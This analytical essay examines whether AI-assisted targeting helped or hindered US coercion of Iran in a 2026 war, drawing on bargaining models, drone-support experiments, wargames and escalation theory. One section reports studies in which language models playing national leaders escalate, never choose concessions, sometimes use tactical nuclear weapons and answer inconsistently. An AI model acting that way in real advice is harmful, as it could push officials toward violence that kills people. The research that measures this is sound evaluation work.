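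Schmitt calls air power both essential and insufficient. In his view, the opening strikes were powerful and precise, but Washington failed to exploit their tempo, and Iran had time to adapt. He thinks the campaign then drifted into wearing down Iranian forces instead of defeating Iran's strategy. Arquilla, by contrast, sees the speed itself as the mistake. Deptula's supporters would presumably agree with Schmitt, because their theory needs follow-up strikes before the opponent can make repairs.

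A better follow-up is hard to identify. The strikes had already hit leaders, air defences, missile forces and the navy, and the American target list was about 80 percent complete when the ceasefire began. To show that paralysis was possible, planners would need to name targets outside the first 13,000 whose destruction would have changed a decision in Tehran. An army invading through a mountain pass gives aircraft such targets, but Iran relied on dispersed launchers and a narrow sea lane.

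Schmitt also thinks the United States lost its ability to escalate, because it could threaten only more of what Iran had already survived. This seems truer of July than of April, when the threat to hit power plants was still new. By August, Xinhua noted, Trump had repeatedly announced massive strikes and then called them off, which probably weakened the threat further. Joe Funderburke, quoted in Small Wars Journal, similarly complains that Washington used up its leverage before it had obtained any compliance it could verify. Fast targeting makes it easier to make that mistake.

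Lance Gordon, also cited by Small Wars Journal, judges the campaign more favourably. He argues that the strikes have indefinitely constrained Iran's ability to project nuclear, proxy or conventional power, and compares this to the containment of Iraq after 1991. His argument is a reasonable defence of the war as brute force, but the comparison with Iraq is weaker, because inspectors dismantled Iraq's weapons on the ground, while Iran is still making missiles and still deters ships from using the strait.

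*Iran in the Box* argued that the strikes were building lasting leverage, but the terms Iran has accepted so far count against that claim. Under the memorandum, Washington got an agreement to dilute uranium and a reopened strait, but lost both within a month. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, said after the April ceasefire that it was too soon to tell whether the war had served American interests. That caution was sensible at the time, and a settlement could still change the verdict. But by December the bombing had long been over and much of the pressure since then had come from the blockade, so a late concession would be weak evidence that the air campaign worked.

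### What the case can show about AI

Three features of the war would have made coercion difficult with any method of choosing targets.

The war's aims were unclear. Within five weeks Trump demanded unconditional surrender, claimed victory, and offered a negotiated settlement with sanctions relief. Iranian leaders could not tell what it would take to end the war, and had reason to think it might take their own removal.

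Iran also faced no threat of a ground invasion. Pape's hammer-and-anvil theory would predict poor results from aircraft alone, however good their targeting, and the concessions in Bosnia, Kosovo and Lebanon all came while ground forces were fighting or gathering nearby. Iran could disperse its launchers without worrying that troops would then overrun them.

Finally, Iran could hurt the world economy from its own coast. In the bargaining model, this raises the attacker's cost of war, c, far more than saving analysts' time could lower it. Iran could use this leverage without defeating the American air force, and it would have had the same leverage in a war without AI.

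These factors explain most of the outcome, but they don't show that AI made no difference. One failure is weak evidence about a tool when failure was likely anyway. Suppose we start by giving a 50 percent chance to each of two possibilities, that AI targeting has no effect on coercion and that it doubles the chance of success. In the invented example built on Horowitz and Reiter's findings, an attempt to remove a government's leaders had a 7 percent chance of working, so failure would be 93 percent likely if AI has no effect and 86 percent likely if it doubles the chance of success. After one failure, our confidence that AI doubles the chance should drop only from 50 to 48 percent.

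Failure on an easier demand is stronger evidence against an AI effect. If the July campaign had an average attempt's 36 percent chance of success, AI that doubled the chance would have raised it to 72 percent. Failure would be 64 percent likely without that effect and 28 percent likely with it, so confidence in the doubling should fall from 50 to about 30 percent. The demand over the strait was probably harder than average, for the reasons Schmitt gives, so confidence should fall by less than that.

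The war counts heavily against the boldest claim for AI, that finding and striking targets fast enough will make an opponent give in without the use of ground troops. One clear failure is enough to refute a claim that something always works. The war barely changes the case for the more modest claim that AI somewhat improves the odds that an opponent gives in.

One way to learn more from a single war is to check whether concessions grew with the number of strikes. Two weeks into the war, after strikes on 6,000 targets, Iran had conceded nothing. At 10,000 targets, it refused the 15 points and asked for reparations. At about 13,000, it put forward its ten points, which softened its position on the strait by offering to reopen it under a protocol and repeated the pledge on nuclear weapons. But Iran still asked for reparations, and it added demands for an end to sanctions and the release of frozen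 assets. If the additional strikes that AI made possible pushed Tehran towards compliance, their effect was too weak to distinguish from that of Trump's threat against the power plants, which came in the same week.

### A comparison that would isolate AI's effect

Because the same war cannot be fought twice, with and without the software, researchers need to compare cases that differ in how staffs found their targets but are alike in the demand, the opponent's stakes, the threat on the ground and the opponent's means of hitting back.

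No past campaign is a good comparison. The June 2025 war had the same opponent and similar demands, but Israel used AI in that one too. In 1988, the United States attacked Iran's navy without AI after an Iranian mine damaged an American warship. Shipping in the Gulf was at stake, and Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq that summer. But Iraq's army was then driving Iranian troops back, so the Iranian government faced pressure on the ground that it did not face in 2026.

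Records from inside the 2026 campaign would be more useful. For each target, Central Command could establish whether it came from analysts' prewar list or from Maven, and how long staff spent on it. That would show how many strikes depended on the software and when they took place. If nearly all of those strikes came in the last two weeks, AI could hardly explain anything Iran decided before then.

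Researchers could next study what those particular strikes did. A system that ranks targets creates cutoffs like those Dell and Querubin used to study Vietnam. If commanders struck the top 300 targets on a given day, the 300th and 301st were probably much alike, so researchers could compare missile launches or attacks on ships near each in the following weeks. They would have to exclude targets struck the next day. The comparison would measure whether software-chosen strikes weakened Iran's forces, which is the denial half of the chain.

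Larry Lewis, who advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries can't say whether their AI tools are making things better or worse if they don't assess the effects of operations that use them. He was talking about civilian casualties, but the point applies equally to coercion. To know whether AI helped coerce Iran, Central Command would need to have kept careful assessments, and the dispute over Iran's missiles suggests that some of the early ones were badly wrong.

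None of this would show why the Iranian government chose as it did in April, June or July. It made each decision once, for the whole country, so there is no group of other governments to compare it with. Evidence of its reasons has to come from the people who decided. Such evidence about Saddam Hussein's choices in 2003 emerged only after an invasion had removed him from power.

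## Do cheaper strikes make leaders readier to use force?

AI targeting may have made the war with Iran easier to start while doing little to make Iran concede. In the bargaining model, a state that stands to lose less by fighting demands more and fights more often, but real leaders may not react this way. The best evidence on how they react comes from armed drones, which keep pilots out of danger and which scholars have studied for well over a decade.

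### What voters will support

Critics of drones often argue that leaders are cautious about using force because voters hate losing soldiers, and that drones remove this reason for caution. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, tested how voters respond. They gave a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults a mock news story about al-Qaeda camps in Yemen. Each person read a randomly chosen version in which the United States planned to attack with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, then rated the plan on a seven-point scale from "definitely do not carry out attack" to "definitely carry out attack". Walsh and Schulzke repeated the experiment with 1,202 people recruited online.

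Large shares of readers backed the attack in all three versions. The odds of giving the plan the top rating were 28 percent lower for paratroopers than for drones in the first sample, and 35 to 37 percent lower in the second. The gap in the share of readers is smaller than these figures suggest. If half of the drone readers gave the top rating, 28 percent lower odds would mean that 42 percent of the paratrooper readers did, a difference of eight points. The drone attack posed no risk to Americans, while the paratroopers would land among armed militants.

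Support for drones and for crewed aircraft was statistically indistinguishable in both samples. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that after decades of American control of the air, the public regards all air warfare as fairly safe. If so, the public already had few worries about air strikes that AI could remove.

A stronger version of the critics' argument is based on moral hazard, a concept from insurance: people who have cover may take more risks because someone else bears the loss. Sarah Kreps and John Kaag argue that drones work the same way, so that a public that bears none of the burden will accept unnecessary wars. Walsh and Schulzke tested this with a story about American forces helping Iraqi troops defend a bridge. Half of the roughly 1,150 participants read that the alternatives, such as sending weapons or flying in more Iraqi soldiers, would probably work, and the other half read that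 they probably wouldn't.

Readers of the drone version still took the alternatives into account, which suggests that drones don't make people careless. Good alternatives cut the odds of stronger support by about 49 percent for a drone strike, 37 percent for an air strike and 55 percent for ground troops. The difference between drones and ground troops could easily be due to chance.

Even the modest preference for drones over ground troops may partly reflect what people infer about the conflict from the choice of weapon, since leaders may pick drones where the ground is especially dangerous. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) reports three experiments in which support for drone strikes and for ground troops no longer differed once participants believed that the weather had determined the choice.

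However, *Proliferated Drones*, a project of the Washington think tank CNAS, reports clear differences in attitudes to drones and crewed aircraft among 259 Americans, who were asked about, for example, sending forces into a potentially hostile area. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but the questions also differed from Walsh and Schulzke's scenario, in which the militants had no weapon that could reach an aeroplane.

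### What officers would order

Military professionals seem to respond to drones much more strongly than voters, who don't order strikes. In one survey experiment, 78 officers and defence officials at two US Air Force colleges imagined they were planners advising on a strike against a rival's chemical weapons plant. All of them read that the enemy had a 50 percent chance of attacking the force sent and that the mission had a moderate chance of success, and only the type of force varied. A companion experiment asked 1,609 members of the public whether they approved of the same mission, and varied both the type of force and the chance of success.

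| Force sent | Officers who would launch | Public approval, low chance of success | Public approval, high chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 8% | 16% | 53% |
| Crewed aircraft | 31% | 20% | 61% |
| Drones | 63% | 40% | 77% |

The estimates are rough because each group had only about 26 officers. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 42 to 80 percent for drones and from 15 to 52 percent for crewed bombers. Still, the gap between drones and ground troops is far too wide to be due to chance. The officers' written reasons also fit this result, since a third of the drone group mentioned the low risk to American forces and nobody in the other two groups did.

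Members of the public cared more about success than about the type of force. A high chance of success raised approval by 37 to 41 points, while sending drones instead of ground troops raised it by about 24. So AI might win more support for a strike by making success seem likely than by replacing ground troops. But voters do not automatically believe that AI will make a strike more likely to succeed. Participants in Walsh and Schulzke's study thought drones were no more likely to succeed than aircraft or ground troops.

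The officers' answers are the best evidence that professionals recommend force more readily when it puts Americans in less danger. This evidence applies only in part to AI targeting, because targeting software leaves the crew in the aircraft and does little for their safety when the opponent's air defences are already weak.

In a wargame from the same line of research, seven teams of officers had to choose an aircraft for a reconnaissance flight near a hostile border. Six sent a drone alone, and the seventh sent a drone alongside a crewed plane. One naval officer advised, "Don't risk a life, send unmanned." These choices show how much the officers valued not putting a crew at risk, but the game required them to fly the mission, so it can't show whether drones lead to more missions.

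Direct tests of AI advice have mostly measured a narrower decision, whether to approve a particular target. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Colin Holbrook and colleagues had volunteers in a simulated drone mission judge whether figures they saw briefly were enemies or civilians, and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually reversed themselves, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

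The volunteers weren't trained officers, and nobody's life was at stake. If officers defer to software in the same way, a staff will approve more strikes once a campaign is under way, and more of them will be mistakes. But a president or prime minister decides whether to start a campaign, and doesn't review targets one by one. To test that decision, an experiment would have to present senior officials with the same crisis, with and without an AI-prepared strike plan, and compare how many chose to attack.

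### Do states with drones fight more?

Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, predicts that as machines replace people in combat, conflict will become "more frequent, but less definitive". It would be more frequent because each side would have less to lose by fighting. It would also settle less, because wars usually end when both sides have learned enough to agree on what further fighting would bring. When machines fight machines, each side learns whose machines are better but little about how much the other will bear, because losing a machine hurts so little. A dispute over resolve can therefore continue after the fighting stops and lead to more fighting later.

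The strikes, pauses and cancelled strikes between the United States and Iran since July somewhat resemble this pattern. But oil prices and the two blockades made that conflict expensive for both governments, so cheap combat can't be the whole explanation.

Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann are more sceptical about how much drones change. In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, they argue that drones will not decide wars between states, because air defences can shoot them down, but that governments will keep using them against terrorists and domestic opponents. This conflicts with Gartzke less than it seems to, since a weapon can be used often without deciding a war. The point about air defences also applies less to AI targeting, which works equally well with stealth bombers and cruise missiles.

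In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make leaders more willing to use force, but that the resulting clashes are less likely to grow into wider wars. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he described the first effect as "increasing the range of situations in which leaders are willing to deploy military force". He counts the resulting moral hazard among the problems drones raise.

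There is statistical evidence on weapons and the start of conflicts for ballistic missiles, an older technology that also puts no crew at risk. *Ballistic Missiles and International Conflict* compares pairs of states from 1946 to 2007, treating each state in turn as the possible challenger. Challengers that had ballistic missiles were significantly more likely to start a crisis. But governments buy missiles when they expect a fight, and a statistical model can only partly correct for that.

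The same difficulty arises with Azerbaijan's drones. Azerbaijan used Turkish-made Bayraktars to destroy about a billion dollars' worth of Armenian equipment in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, but it had wanted that territory back since losing it in the early 1990s, long before it had the drones. They did not give it the motive for war, though they probably influenced when it attacked and certainly helped it win.

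Schwartz, Chin and Bartos report in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (2025) that 40 states used drones in 2023, up from 16 in 2018, and that the number of non-state groups launching drone attacks rose from 6 to 91. Much of this growth must reflect wider access to drones, and some of the users would have fought with other weapons without them.

Schwartz and colleagues give examples of governments that used drone supplies to take part in foreign civil wars without risking their own soldiers. China was unwilling to send troops into Myanmar's civil war but supplied the military government with drones. In Sudan, Iran and Egypt provided drones to the army, while the United Arab Emirates provided them to its main opponent, the Rapid Support Forces. They add that cheap drones arguably made Ethiopia's government less willing to negotiate peace, so cheaper weapons can make an attacker harder to satisfy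 as well as readier to start a war.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, might extend these effects. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, uses a game-theoretic model in which major powers confront each other over a third country. In the model, such weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting, or raising its political benefit. Each effect is uncertain and would be marginal. The dissertation's survey found that robotic weapons did not significantly change Russian public support for an intervention, and that moral arguments had the most influence.

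### American strikes since 2024

The United States used force much more often after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. ACLED, which records armed conflict worldwide, counted about 530 American air attacks in his first six months, nearly as many as the 555 in President Biden's four years. Most of the attacks under Trump were against the Houthi movement in Yemen. The United States then began sinking boats that it accused of carrying drugs, struck militants in Nigeria in December, and raided Venezuela in January 2026. The Iran campaign that began in February was far larger than all of these combined.

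Maven is a poor explanation for the timing, because Central Command was already using it in 2024, while Biden was president. The change in early 2025 was a new president with different views about when to strike.

Over the longer term, the number of strikes hasn't followed the technology either. In 2017, the year Project Maven began, the American-led coalition fighting Islamic State released nearly 40,000 weapons in Iraq and Syria, and the number fell steeply after the group lost its territory. Such totals are hard to compare because the coalition counted weapons, ACLED counts events that may each involve many bombs, and Central Command counted targets in Iran. Even so, the big changes follow particular wars and presidents.

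AI may still have had an effect, since we can't tell from the totals how many strikes a president would have ordered without it. AI could also lengthen campaigns that leaders would have started anyway, as it seems to have done in Gaza.

On 3 January 2026, American special forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas under cover of air strikes and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The Trump administration had spent months accusing him of leading a trafficking network and had built up a large naval force in the Caribbean. Trump afterwards also spoke of American access to Venezuela's oil. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, but public accounts leave unclear what the model did. Its use in the raid is not evidence that it was a reason for ordering the raid, and the administration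 already had its motives and ships in place.

Trump ordered the attack on Iran while negotiations were still going on, and his declared reasons were Iran's nuclear programme, its missiles and the nature of its government. He had already spent the money to move a very large force across the world, so the cost of analysts' work was not holding him back.

Recent experience probably mattered more than software. In June 2025 American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites, and a ceasefire followed two days later. The Caracas raid was over within hours. No American died in either operation. A leader who generalised from them could easily expect another short war, and Trump forecast one of four to five weeks. But both operations had used brute force against a few targets rather than coercion.

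Nobody has published evidence that AI figured in the decision to attack Iran. Any influence was probably indirect. A staff that can offer its president a thousand targets for the first day makes a very large opening attack look manageable, even if the president doesn't know how the list was made. This influence would be hard to prove even with the minutes of the meetings, because planners had been collecting Iranian targets for decades and could have offered a long list without AI.

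### The first cost and the later ones

The Iran war turned out to be very expensive. Sputnik's *Conflict With Iran Cost US More Than $48 Billion* (2026) quotes the figure from Arthur Miller, a Pentagon budget official, and Press TV's *Pentagon admits $48.3 billion war-on-Iran bill* (2026) notes that it excludes damage to American bases. The Russian and Iranian governments own these outlets and have an interest in a large number, but the figure is consistent with a Reuters report from a month earlier. That report, Stewart's *US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion* (2026), uses Pentagon data showing that the cost had risen by more than 25 percent since July, which implies a July estimate of under $38 billion.

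DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Estimates the US Has Spent Over $47 Billion on Iran War*, gives the two largest known items from the Reuters report. The Pentagon needs $29 billion to replace munitions and $6 billion to replace lost equipment, including aircraft and many drones. DeCamp, who writes for an antiwar site, thinks both figures are probably too low. Together they make up about three-quarters of the October total.

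AI targeting saved almost none of the $48.3 billion cost. If it cut the work of preparing each target by 50 to 100 hours, as the claims of Palantir's technology chief imply, and an analyst's time costs $100 an hour, it saved $65 million to $130 million on 13,000 targets. That is between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the total. In the earlier example of the bargaining model, cutting the attacker's cost by 0.3 percent raises the chance of war from 25 percent to 25.1 percent, so the money AI saved can't explain why anyone went to war.

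The time AI targeting saves is a better reason than the money it saves to expect leaders to be readier to use force. In a three-week crisis, no amount of money can produce six months of analysts' work, so a leader without either the software or a target list prepared in advance would have no large strike option to consider. The software may matter most against opponents that planners had not expected to fight, which excludes Iran.

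Second, cheaper strikes could matter because leaders may weigh only the cost of starting a war. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack is worth 10 to a leader, the opening strikes cost 12, and there is a one-in-three chance of a long war that costs another 45. The expected total cost is 12 + 15 = 27. A leader who counts the total refuses to attack, and so does one who counts only the opening strikes, because 12 is more than 10. If better technology halves the cost of the opening strikes to 6, the expected total is still 21, so the first leader still refuses, but the second attacks because 6 is less than 10.

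In this example, cheaper entry does not change the careful leader's decision, but it leads the careless leader to go to war. Although the technology has made that war cheaper, it is still expected to cost twice its value.

Leaders have several reasons to think like the second one. Their staffs can estimate the cost of the opening strikes quite well because it depends mostly on their own forces, while later costs depend on what the opponent does, as when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. Much of the later cost also falls on other people, such as motorists and the Congress that has to pay for new missiles. Early public support can also mislead leaders. Walsh and Schulzke note that the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq all began with considerable public support and lost it as the fighting went on, and that their own experiments measure only support for starting the fighting.

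In 2026 the war's later consequences came in stages. Oil was at $100 a barrel two weeks into the war, and by July American commanders were short of interceptors. In November Trump's party lost the midterm elections. The president's party nearly always loses seats at the midterms, so the war may not have been the cause, though high fuel prices are unlikely to have helped.

These costs eventually restrained the president. Maven was presumably at least as fast in July as it had been in February, but Trump stopped the July strikes after General Caine warned about interceptors, and eight days later cancelled a larger attack he had already authorised.

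## Do faster strikes make crises escalate?

Some of the heaviest later losses in the Iran war resulted from Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and its closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Strategists call this horizontal escalation, because it widened the war to new places, targets and parties. Vertical escalation raises the intensity of the fighting, as the United States would have done in April if it had bombed Iran's power plants. If fast targeting makes opponents more likely to escalate in either way, opening strikes that bring the attacker few losses will lead to wars with heavy losses more often than leaders expect.

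### How speed could cause escalation

The most familiar worry is that leaders will have less time to decide. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports fears of "flash wars", in which autonomous weapons act so fast that a conflict escalates before anyone intends it to. AI-enabled targeting is slower because people approve the strikes, but it can still rush the government under attack. If 50 sites are hit in a day, ministers can wait to see whether the attacker's aims are limited. If 1,000 are hit, they may be unable to tell whether the attacker wants to pressure them or overthrow them, or even to reach each other.

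A government may also fire its missiles early because it expects to lose them. Suppose firing the whole force now is worth 10 to the government, and a settlement is worth 20. If it waits a day, there is a 20 percent chance that mediators reach a settlement. If they fail, it fires whatever it has left. If the attacker destroys a share q of the missiles during that day,

value of waiting = 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 × (1 − q) = 12 − 8q

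Waiting is better than firing as long as q, the share of the government's missiles that the attacker destroys each day, is below 25 percent. If the attacker destroys 5 percent a day, waiting is worth 11.6 and the government holds its fire. If the attacker destroys 30 percent a day, waiting is worth 9.6 and the government fires, although its aims and its hopes of a settlement are the same.

Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, describes two versions of a similar argument about the period before a war starts, both from a journal issue on new weapons. Michael Horowitz thinks fast autonomous weapons could tempt states to strike first in a crisis, though states might hold back if they doubt the weapons will work. Jacquelyn Schneider thinks crises are least stable when armed forces rely on centralised information systems that an enemy can attack. The enemy gains by disabling the system early,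 and the side that relies on it gains by acting before that happens. A force that runs its targeting through one platform, as Maven's users do, would fit her description if an opponent had a way to disable the platform.

Governments that expect to lose their leaders may authorise local commanders in advance to fire, which makes mistakes more likely. Even without such authority, local officers can bring states close to war. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without authorisation from Moscow. The United States came close to bombing the air defence sites on the island.

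The risk grows with the number of commanders. Suppose 31 of them each have a 1 percent chance, on any given day, of attacking something their government would have spared. The chance that at least one does so is 27 percent in a day (1 − 0.99³¹) and 89 percent in a week.

Finally, a weaker side may widen a war on purpose because it can't win where the attacker is strong. If it can't protect its airfields, it can attack shipping, or the attacker's allies and their energy plants. In the bargaining model, this makes fighting less worthwhile for the attacker. Faster strikes may make the weaker side run out of other options sooner, but it would probably run out in a slower war too.

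### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg used wargames to test whether losing a crew changes how people respond to a shootdown. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to the same crisis, in which a fictional state called Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died.

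None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes. They preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The other three teams all recommended strikes, and two also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

Only seven teams took part, but all three assigned to the crewed plane chose strikes and none of the four assigned to the drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes anyway, the chance that all three would be assigned to the crewed plane is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when rescuers had saved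 its pilot.

The games had no opposing team, so they show how one side responds to an attack but not whether the two sides would keep retaliating. Restraint could also invite more attacks. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders who expect no retaliation may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones, which is consistent with his view that drones make clashes more frequent but less likely to escalate.

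This reassuring result doesn't apply to AI targeting. The teams held back because their own side had lost only a machine. Targeting software doesn't remove the attacker's aircrews, and it helps the attacker kill more people faster. Iran in 2026 was closer to the teams whose crew had died, all of which chose to hit back.

In a wargame described in RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, the speed of autonomous weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every side had AI and autonomous weapons. Players changed how much freedom their weapons had in order to signal resolve. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at recognising an opponent's attempts to de-escalate.

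The first deaths in the game "really raised the temperature", the lead researcher, Yuna Wong, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone much caring. Wong's account agrees with Lin-Greenberg's on the effect of deaths. The evidence about speed is weaker because RAND described a single exploratory game, and no second group played the same crisis with slower weapons. The weapons in the game could also act without a person approving each strike, which Maven does not allow.

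### Crises played by language models

Military staffs already use language models to draft plans, so researchers have tested how the models behave in simulated crises. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as leaders of rival nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally chose an extreme one. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario.

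In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne adapted them from the 44-step "escalation ladder" that the strategist Herman Kahn described in 1965. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one.

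Both sides raised nuclear alerts or made nuclear threats in 95 percent of the games. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear moves. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of some kind, but no player chose one, even when it was losing badly.

Deadlines strongly affected how GPT-5.2 played. Nine games had no explicit time limit and twelve ended by a fixed turn. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game and won 75 percent of those with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

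This is weaker evidence about hurried decisions than it seems. The players went through the same steps of reasoning on every turn, so a deadline did not give them less time to think. The deadline set when a losing position became a final defeat, and a player about to lose everything had no reason to hold back, much like the government that fires its missiles because it expects to lose them. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so some of the difference may come from the scenarios themselves.

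Simulated leaders who never concede are a poor guide to how often a bombed government will, because real governments sometimes concede when they face a deadline. In April, Iran accepted a ceasefire on the day that Trump's deadline, backed by a threat against its power plants, was due to expire.

Other models seem to overestimate escalation in real wars. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked several to assess the war on Iran as it unfolded. Some, including Gemini 3.1 Flash, overestimated the chance that Iran would formally leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after its leaders were killed. They gave too little weight to how firmly states keep such commitments, even when their survival is at stake.

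The largest recent test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It tested eight AI models on 151 scenarios, varied which country made the decision, and repeated each question five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of answers and chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. For three of the models, the share of nuclear answers rose by 4 to 8 percentage points when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The country the model was advising made a bigger difference, with nuclear answers averaging 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States.

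The answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to people, so we can't tell whether a panel of officers would have been more consistent.

Results also differ a good deal between studies. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games in Payne's study, while Jensen and colleagues found a slightly later version among the least forceful models in crises and never saw it choose to use nuclear weapons. Payne's models were players who could win or lose, whereas those in Jensen's study only gave advice. Developers have since released newer models, so neither ranking reliably predicts how the models that armed forces use next will behave.

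No government has said that it lets language models decide whether to escalate. If the models influence escalation, they probably do so through the options they draft for military staff. A model that gives inconsistent answers could list a severe option in the morning and omit it in the afternoon, and officers who asked only once would not know.

### Does technology cause escalation or follow it?

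The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge doubts that new weapons cause much escalation that would not have happened anyway. She examined three Cold War cases in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019) and concluded that technology is "a sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient, condition for escalation". She argues that leaders escalate for political and strategic reasons, which may lead them to look for weapons that make escalation possible.

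South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns* describes the case of MC 48, a strategy NATO adopted in 1954 that relied on massive nuclear retaliation when the technology for carrying it out was still rudimentary. As the technology improved and the threats became feasible, policymakers grew more cautious. If better weapons had been driving escalation, threats should have increased as the technology improved.

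The article finds a similar pattern between India and Pakistan. In 2019 India bombed a target inside Pakistan without Rafale fighters, though its prime minister later said he wished it had had them. But the article notes that Talmadge's lessons may apply less well to neighbours of unequal strength. When the stronger side acquires a weapon that favours striking first, the weaker side has more reason to fear an attack and, because they are so close, little time to react.

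Many fears about accidental war have also proved exaggerated. Cold War policymakers worried that malfunctions, false alarms and unauthorised actions by officers might start a nuclear war (CNAS 2024). None did, though the incident over Cuba suggests that luck played a part.

AI could still affect escalation under Talmadge's position. If a weapon is necessary for some escalation, removing it would prevent that escalation, even though leaders' aims supplied the motive. In Grauer's account of her argument, technology can also accelerate pressures that come from politics. So the useful test for Iran in 2026 is whether it would have escalated in much the same way if the same attack had been slower.

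### Iran's escalation in 2026

Iran had given authority to local commanders long before AI targeting existed. According to The Soufan Center (2026), the Revolutionary Guard announced its "mosaic defence" in 2005 and reorganised itself into 31 separate commands. CAPSS, an Indian military think tank, reports that each command has its own intelligence staff, stocks of missiles and drones, and authority to act on general instructions issued in advance. CAPSS traces the idea to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Iran saw a neighbouring government fall within weeks. To Vima's *Tehran’s Mosaic* explains that the planners expected a war with the United States or Israel to kill many of Iran's leaders, and wanted the rest of the system to keep fighting.

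The strikes that killed Khamenei and the head of the Guard, Mohammad Pakpour, triggered Iran's activation of the plan. RFE/RL reported experts' warnings that the plan raised the risk of miscalculation. On 1 March Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wrote that it "enables us to decide when—and how—war will end". To kill leaders, an attacker needs good intelligence and a few accurate bombs, but does not need to strike a thousand targets in a day.

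It is also unclear how much delegation made the war worse. Iran accepted a ceasefire in April, and it paused its attacks in July when the Americans paused theirs. It would have struggled to stop shooting if 31 commanders had been acting entirely on their own. Local commanders may have ordered some of the attacks on ships that ended the June agreement, but those attacks were consistent with the government's public claim to control the strait.

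There is little sign that Iran rushed to fire its missiles before losing them. If US intelligence was right in May, Iran had fired less than a third of its missiles in 38 days of bombing. It had lost launchers slowly, at about 1 percent a day on the May estimate and about 2 percent a day on the April one. The government in the earlier example would hold its fire at either rate.

Iran may have wanted to fire more, however. Some launchers were stuck behind collapsed tunnel entrances, and crews that come out to fire risk being found. Iran probably also suffered losses faster in the first days, when its commanders knew least about how much would survive.

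The widening of the war is the most important escalation to explain. Iran also faced an AI-assisted campaign in June 2025 but responded much more cautiously then.

| | June 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Israel for 12 days, with one American raid on nuclear sites | The United States and Israel together for 38 days |
| AI used to help choose targets | Yes | Yes |
| Most senior leaders killed | Chief of staff and head of the Revolutionary Guard | Supreme leader and head of the Revolutionary Guard |
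| Where Iran struck | Israel, and one American base in Qatar after giving notice | Israel, American bases and the Gulf states |
| Strait of Hormuz | Open | Closed |

Israel and the United States used AI in both campaigns, so its use alone can't explain the difference. The killing of the supreme leader and the scale of American involvement are more plausible explanations. In the second war, Trump also called for a new regime in Tehran as well as surrender. The comparison can't completely rule out an effect of strike tempo, because the 2026 campaign was also much larger.

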